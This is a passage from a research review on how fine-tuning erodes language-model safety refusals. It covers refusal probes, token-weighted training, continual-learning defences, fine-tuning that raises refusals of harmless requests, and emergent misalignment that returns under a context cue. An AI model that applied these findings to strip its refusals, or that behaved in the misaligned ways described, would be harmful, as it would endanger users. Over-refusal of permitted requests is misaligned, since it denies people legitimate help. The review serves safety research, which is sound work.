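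Qi and colleagues suggest that this is why benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals so quickly. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many fine-tuning datasets start with the answer itself. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, and the resulting changes may also affect how refusals begin. Training Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Training it on database queries raised the rate to 13.6% in ten steps and 14.9% by the end.

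To protect the openings, they weakened the training signal for tokens that had already become more probable than in the original model. Each token's gradient gets the weight

w = 2 / [1 + (p_tuned / p_original)^β]

where p is the probability of the training token and β sets the strength of the protection. The weight is 1 at the start of training. If the token's probability triples, the weight falls to 0.2 when β is 2, but only to about 0.94 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. For comparison, they also tried 0.1 for every token. The table shows the rate of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which started at 1.5%.

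| New data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Strong protection of first tokens | Weak protection of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| School math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Strongly protecting the first tokens kept refusals nearly intact and only slightly weakened the new skill, except in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. But weakly protecting all tokens worked almost as well on the two datasets that had weakened refusals most, so the results from harmless fine-tuning don't show that the first tokens need special protection. The evidence for that comes from training on openly harmful examples, where weak protection of all tokens failed and strong protection of the first tokens largely worked.

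The protected runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage normally occurs. Qi and colleagues found that this helped, though they credit most of the improvement to the new objective. Gemma 1.1 7B hardly changed even without protection, possibly because they trained it at a quarter of the learning rate. The same three datasets raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

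Safety training can cover more than the opening of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, later benign fine-tuning weakened its refusals less. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

### Whether the probes read harm or wording

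The harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' experiment came from two safety benchmarks and the harmless ones mostly from Dolly, so the probe might have separated them by the style of each source rather than by harmfulness. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. The table shows the median separation that remained after fine-tuning.

| Test | Request, weakened | Request, held | Template, weakened | Template, held |
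|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frozen probe | 103% | 101% | 38% | 87% |
| Linear probe retrained on tuned model | 103% | 102% | 67% | 95% |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 102% | 101% | 51% | 90% |
| Requests matched for length | 102% | 101% | 41% | 87% |
| Safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording | 96% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| Requests from other sources | 84% | 94% | 46% | 89% |

Retraining the linear probe recovered about half of the apparent loss at the template's last token. That half came from a change in how the activations encode the distinction. The retrained probe couldn't recover the rest.

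Matching the length of the requests made little difference, but matching their wording made the loss at the template's last token much smaller. With wording matched, that loss was no larger in Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B where refusals had weakened than where they had held. Some of the drift in the main experiment may therefore depend on the style of the harmful requests as well as their content.

The results on requests from new sources also weaken the claim that nothing changes at the request. Even in the original models, the probes did worse on these requests than on the main set, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. The near-perfect scores on the main set therefore partly reflect where its requests came from. After fine-tuning that weakened refusals, a median of 84% of the separation on the new sources remained.

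This matters for one use Cao and colleagues propose, monitoring a tuned model with a probe set up on the original. With its original threshold, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, even before fine-tuning. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

The second probe therefore seems to detect the model's inclination to refuse more than harmfulness itself. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training also ties refusals to harmless wording that often appears in harmful requests. By contrast, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) treats the template tokens that open the model's turn as the clearest sign of the model's safety assessment. It found that reinserting them partway through an answer made harmful content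 easier to detect from the activations. Both views could be right if these tokens carry information about harm as well as a tendency to refuse.

Even if the probe does detect harmfulness, the model may not be using that information. Cao and colleagues also point to evidence that base models represent harmfulness before safety training. The survival of this representation at the request's last token may therefore mean that fine-tuning spared something the model learned in pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about the link that safety training added between a harmful request and a refusal.

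### Restoring refusals with ten examples

The ten-example experiment by Zheng and colleagues tests that link more directly, although its first round of training was meant to undermine refusals. Training on ten examples lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten other examples, with refusals written by the original model, brought the rate back to about 99%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model which requests are harmful, so Zheng and colleagues see the loss as spurious forgetting.

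However, the score covers only harmful requests, and all ten repair examples were refusals. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also score close to 100%, so the restored model should be tested on harmless requests too. Refusing only the harmful ones would still not prove that the original safety training had survived. Even a base model behaves much more safely once its answer opens with an apology, and ten examples might be enough to teach it that opening. Training the base model on the same ten examples would test this. If the base model still complied with most harmful requests, the tuned model had probably kept something from its safety training.

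Adding refusals during fine-tuning can be much less effective. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca mixed with 1,000 safety examples. The model still gave the most harmful kind of answer to 22.1% of requests, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples. The instruction data kept pushing the model toward compliance throughout training. The refusals also came from a public dataset rather than from the model itself, which may have made them less effective.

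Zheng and colleagues also repeated the first round of training with the bottom layers of the model frozen. Without freezing, the model complied with 99.8% of the harmful requests. With three layers frozen it complied with 79.6%, and with six, 1.15%. They present this as a sign of spurious forgetting, not as a defence against attacks. But a model with six frozen layers may also have learned less from the ten examples, so we can't tell from the compliance rate alone whether freezing protected the old behaviour better.

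## Whether safety is forgotten differently from skills

The features that seem to make safety a special case also describe many of the skills that models lose in fine-tuning. The argument for treating safety as a special case is that refusals disappear faster than skills, different data removes them, the model's behavior changes but its abilities don't, and a little training reverses the change. Each claim has some support. For example, ten steps of training on harmless conversation summaries were enough to weaken Llama 2's refusals, and ten examples restored refusals that an earlier round of training had removed.

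### Instructions, news articles and refusals

Kalajdzievski found an early sign that the data that harms safety differs from the data that harms skills. He gave 50 random harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, to Llama 2 7B Chat and two versions of it fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, then checked the answers by hand. The original model refused 32 requests, the version trained on news articles refused 24, and the version trained on OpenOrca's instructions refused 16. Neither fine-tuned version refused anything that the original had answered, so the news model had lost a quarter of the original's refusals and the instruction model had lost half.

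On the ARC science questions, the order was reversed, with accuracy falling substantially after training on the news articles and only slightly after training on OpenOrca. Kalajdzievski finds both results intuitive because OpenOrca contains a lot of explicit reasoning, which should help with science questions, but also trains the model to follow instructions, which may make it more likely to follow harmful ones.

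The sample is small. The two tuned models differ by eight in the number of requests they refused, and if both datasets were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The original model refused only 64% of these requests but all of those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so Kalajdzievski's prompts may not have brought out its usual behaviour.

Larger tests have since confirmed the part about refusals. Cao and colleagues found that instruction data weakened refusals far more often than math problems or medical exam questions did. Their study also shows why a single run per dataset is weak evidence. Three runs that differed only in the random seed typically ended up 5 percentage points apart in how often the model complied with harmful requests, and in one case 26 points apart. But the study did not measure skills, so it can't confirm that the order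 reverses.

*CapTrack* measured both safety and skills. When it replaced its legal training data with the same amount of general data, the models' refusals of unsafe requests weakened more, but their answers kept more of their coverage of relevant points. Mathematics and reasoning also declined slightly more with the general data, so not every skill moved in the opposite direction from safety.

### Safety and skills in the same models

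Joshi and colleagues provide the most detailed side-by-side figures. Two of their nine measures of earlier ability are safety tests. WildJailbreak tests whether a model resists prompts designed to get around its safety training, and WildGuardTest tests whether it refuses harmful prompts. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, after supervised fine-tuning of two Qwen2.5 models with the training settings that best combined learning and retention.

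| Model and new task | Following instructions | Code | Mathematics | MMLU | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | −9.0 | +5.8 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| 7B, tool use | −7.4 | −1.6 | −2.9 | −0.3 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| 7B, bar exam | −22.9 | −14.7 | −19.4 | −0.2 | −10.9 | −12.0 |
| 14B, chemistry | −4.4 | +8.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −7.9 | −2.0 |
| 14B, tool use | −3.7 | +3.5 | −2.2 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −1.7 |
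| 14B, bar exam | −2.2 | +7.0 | −19.6 | −0.2 | −17.7 | −6.4 |

In the smaller model, the loss of safety doesn't stand out. Instruction following fell the most after fine-tuning on each task, and fine-tuning on the bar exam questions lowered code and mathematics scores more than either safety score. In the larger model, resistance to jailbreaks fell the most after fine-tuning on two of the tasks and almost as much as mathematics after the third, even though code improved each time.

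Settings that preserve skills therefore preserve ordinary refusals fairly well, but resistance to jailbreaks less so. The WildJailbreak scores started low, at 21.5% for the smaller model and 32.8% for the larger one, so a drop of a few points is a large share of them. The models lost between about a sixth and a quarter of their original score in the chemistry and tool-use runs, where average retention looked good. In the bar exam run, each model lost at least half of its original score.

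On-policy training didn't protect safety much either. After training on the bar exam questions, the 7B model's mathematics score fell by 2.3 points with SDFT, the self-distillation method, and by 19.4 points with supervised fine-tuning. But its WildJailbreak score fell by 9.8 points with SDFT, nearly as much as with supervised fine-tuning. When the models were trained on chemistry and tool use, SDFT lowered both models' WildJailbreak scores more than supervised fine-tuning did. This is some evidence that a method can protect a skill without protecting safety.

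Other results from the same experiments suggest that safety may differ less from skills. Across training settings, the changes in most of the nine measures were strongly correlated, so a setting that damaged skills usually damaged refusals too. This doesn't prove a common mechanism, since a high learning rate could damage two abilities in different ways. Both safety tests also require a written reply, and skills suffered most on tests of that kind, so some of the apparent difference between safety and skills may come from comparing written answers with fixed options.

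### Safety as one more task to retain

If safety is forgotten in the same way as a skill, methods designed to preserve skills should preserve it too. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this by treating safety as the first task in a sequence and the user's data as the second. They safety-trained the base model Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they trained it with LoRA to solve school math problems, label film reviews as positive or negative, or program in Python.

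They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several methods from research on continual learning. One of these, dark experience replay (DER), stores some of the safety examples along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty for departing from those scores:

L = L_new + λ · E‖f(x) − z‖²

Here f(x) is the tuned model's scores for a stored request x, z is the safe model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method, A-GEM, also stores safety examples but uses them to correct the updates. If an update would increase the loss on those examples, A-GEM removes the part of the gradient that conflicts with them:

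g_corrected = g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the tuned model's last hidden states on the new data close to those of the safe model, without storing any old examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three benchmarks, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | Math: unsafe / score | Reviews: unsafe / score | Code: unsafe / score |
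|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

The methods work, and those that store old examples work best, as in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment. But safety needed far less old data. In the math runs, 250 stored examples, a fortieth of the original safety set, kept nearly all the refusals, while replaying a fifth of the old biography questions still left the model unable to answer about a quarter of them. This is probably because one rule covers many requests. The model can give much the same refusal to a harmful request it has never processed before, but each invented person's birthday is a separate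 fact.

In the table's first row, math problems weakened refusals the most, which conflicts with the idea that instructions are what weaken them, although math problems hardly affected Llama 2 7B Chat or most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. The main difference is probably the safety training. Alssum and colleagues' model had only a short round of supervised examples, while released chat models go through much more. Which data weakens refusals therefore seems to depend on how the model learned to refuse, and how fragile safety is in one model may not predict how fragile it is in another.

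Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, although A-GEM preserved safety about as well on harmless data and interfered less with learning the new skill. They base this on a second experiment, in which a tenth of the training data was openly harmful. In the math runs, the share of unsafe responses rose to 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. Training on harmful data is a different problem from forgetting, because the new data directly contradicts the earlier safety training.

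They also tested the models from this second experiment on harmless requests that look harmful. Models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of them, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 3% with LwF. The comparison doesn't include the safe model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether DER made the model more cautious or just preserved the caution it already had. LwF balanced safety against refusing harmless requests better than DER did, but when a fifth of the math data was harmful, its share of unsafe responses jumped to 55.6%.

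### When fine-tuning increases refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can also make a model refuse more requests. Abro and Tahir tested six of their tuned models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. The fine-tuning tasks were resolving ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), picking sentences that answer a question (WikiQA) and answering medical exam questions (MedQA).

| Model and new task | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
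|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, WinoGrande | 96.0% → 81.0% | 2.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0% → 100% | 2.8% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0% → 99.5% | 2.0% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WinoGrande | 88.0% → 75.5% | 8.0% → 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5% → 84.5% | 7.6% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5% → 79.0% | 7.6% → 4.0% |

In all six cases, the two rates moved in the same direction. This looks more like a general change in the tendency to refuse than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A standard calculation from signal detection theory separates the two:

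d′ = z(harmful refused) − z(harmless refused)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Here d′ describes the model's behaviour, whereas the d′ used for probes describes its activations. Llama's d′ was about 2.6 before fine-tuning and 2.5 after WinoGrande, 2.7 after WikiQA and 2.6 after MedQA. So the model distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as before but became more likely to answer both. The exact values mean little because the two sets of requests come from different benchmarks, but the small change in Llama's d′ fits the finding that probes can still detect harmfulness in models that refuse less. Qwen's d′ fell from 3.7 to 3.3 after WinoGrande, so Qwen may have lost some ability to distinguish the two kinds of request.

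*CapTrack* found that after instruction tuning on legal data, models more often refused requests that left out necessary information. Compliance with these requests fell by 17.5% in Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma models, mostly in the small and medium sizes. The paper counts this as forgetting, though refusing a task with missing information can be sensible.

A rise in refusals can also hide severe forgetting elsewhere. The Qwen model trained on medical questions refused harmful requests more often, but its score on school math problems collapsed. A developer who checked only refusals would have concluded that fine-tuning had improved the model.

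### A difference of degree

This Qwen model lost its mathematical ability and refused more often, while the 14B model in Joshi and colleagues' experiments got better at code and worse at resisting jailbreaks. Safety and skills can therefore change independently, but this alone doesn't show that safety is forgotten differently from skills, because skills also change independently of each other. Training on bar exam questions lowered the 14B model's mathematics score by 19.6 points and raised its code score by 7.0.

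The speed of forgetting doesn't distinguish safety from skills either. Old answers in the biography experiment collapsed within a few hundred steps, and so did mT5's answers to trivia questions, which turned into "True" or "False". Joshi and colleagues note that severe forgetting of skills begins early in training.

The distinction between what a model can do and what it does by default is more useful, but it doesn't separate safety from skills. The mT5 model kept at least some ability to answer trivia but produced something else, so its failure was also a change in default behaviour. Kotha and colleagues' account of inferred tasks covers both cases if refusing and answering count as two competing tasks. Safety also depends on skill, because a model can't resist a jailbreak without recognising a harmful request inside a long story or a role-play. Fine-tuning could damage that ability as it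 damages mathematical ability.

Safety seems easier to restore than skills, partly because refusals are easy to teach. Their quick return is therefore weaker evidence that they survived fine-tuning than the return of a random birthday is. Some skills also return without direct retraining, as judging financial statements did in Zheng and colleagues' TRACE experiment.

None of these comparisons controls for when the model learned each behavior or from how much data. Developers usually add safety training near the end, with far less data than pretraining uses, while many of the skills in these tests were learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that information from a recent round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than information from pretraining. Safety may therefore be fragile because it was learned late and from little data, regardless of its content.

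Researchers could test whether safety is forgotten differently by teaching a chat model a rule to decline all questions about trains and a simple, harmless new skill, each at the same stage and with the same number of examples as its safety training. They would then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions. If the skill disappeared as fast as the safety refusals, the timing and amount of training would be the likely cause. If both kinds of refusal disappeared but the skill remained, the cause would be something about refusing. If the model still declined questions about trains but answered harmful requests, safety would be a special case.

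### Emergent misalignment

Lost refusals are easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write code with security flaws. These models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while models in matched control experiments did not.

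Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and the share of answers that a judge model rated as both coherent and clearly misaligned rose sharply. But they found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests. This is nearly the opposite of what happens after harmless fine-tuning, which makes a model more willing to help people who ask for something harmful.

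Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like the model favouring a new behaviour than forgetting an old one. The training data demonstrates bad conduct, and the model generalises from it. A model that had simply forgotten how to give good advice would be more likely to give poor or confused answers than coherent harmful ones. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes further evidence, including work by Nadaf that traced the behaviour to a small set of "persona" directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. It also describes a finding that models can learn to confine their misbehaviour to the trained domain, but only with an added KL penalty, because the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient.

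Forgetting may still play some part. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) intervened on features, which are patterns in a model's activations that researchers can label and adjust. Suppressing a feature labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations" in a Gemma 2 model reduced misaligned answers to about 1%, whether the model had trained on bad medical, legal or security data. Strengthening safety-related features that the training had suppressed also reduced misalignment substantially. So the training had weakened a good tendency as well as strengthening a bad one. The interventions worked less well for models trained on security data, and some of the features that best induced misalignment did not help reverse it.

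Several experiments seemed to reverse emergent misalignment with very little data. *Correct, Don't Delete* reports that 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice realigned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code. The researchers suggested that the health advice mainly suppressed the misalignment. Tennant and colleagues found that even training on MMLU questions reversed the behaviour, and that the reversal tracked the return of general capability, which suggests that ordinary damage to the model's capabilities contributed to the misalignment.

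In Rao and colleagues' first runs, just 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They studied only one base model, but the result casts doubt on other reports of quick repair that didn't control for length.

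Even long retraining may not fully repair a misaligned model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a misaligned GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were then misaligned. But when a system prompt about coding made the context resemble the insecure-code data, the model still occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The retraining had mostly removed access to the bad behaviour, which a cue from the old training could still bring back.
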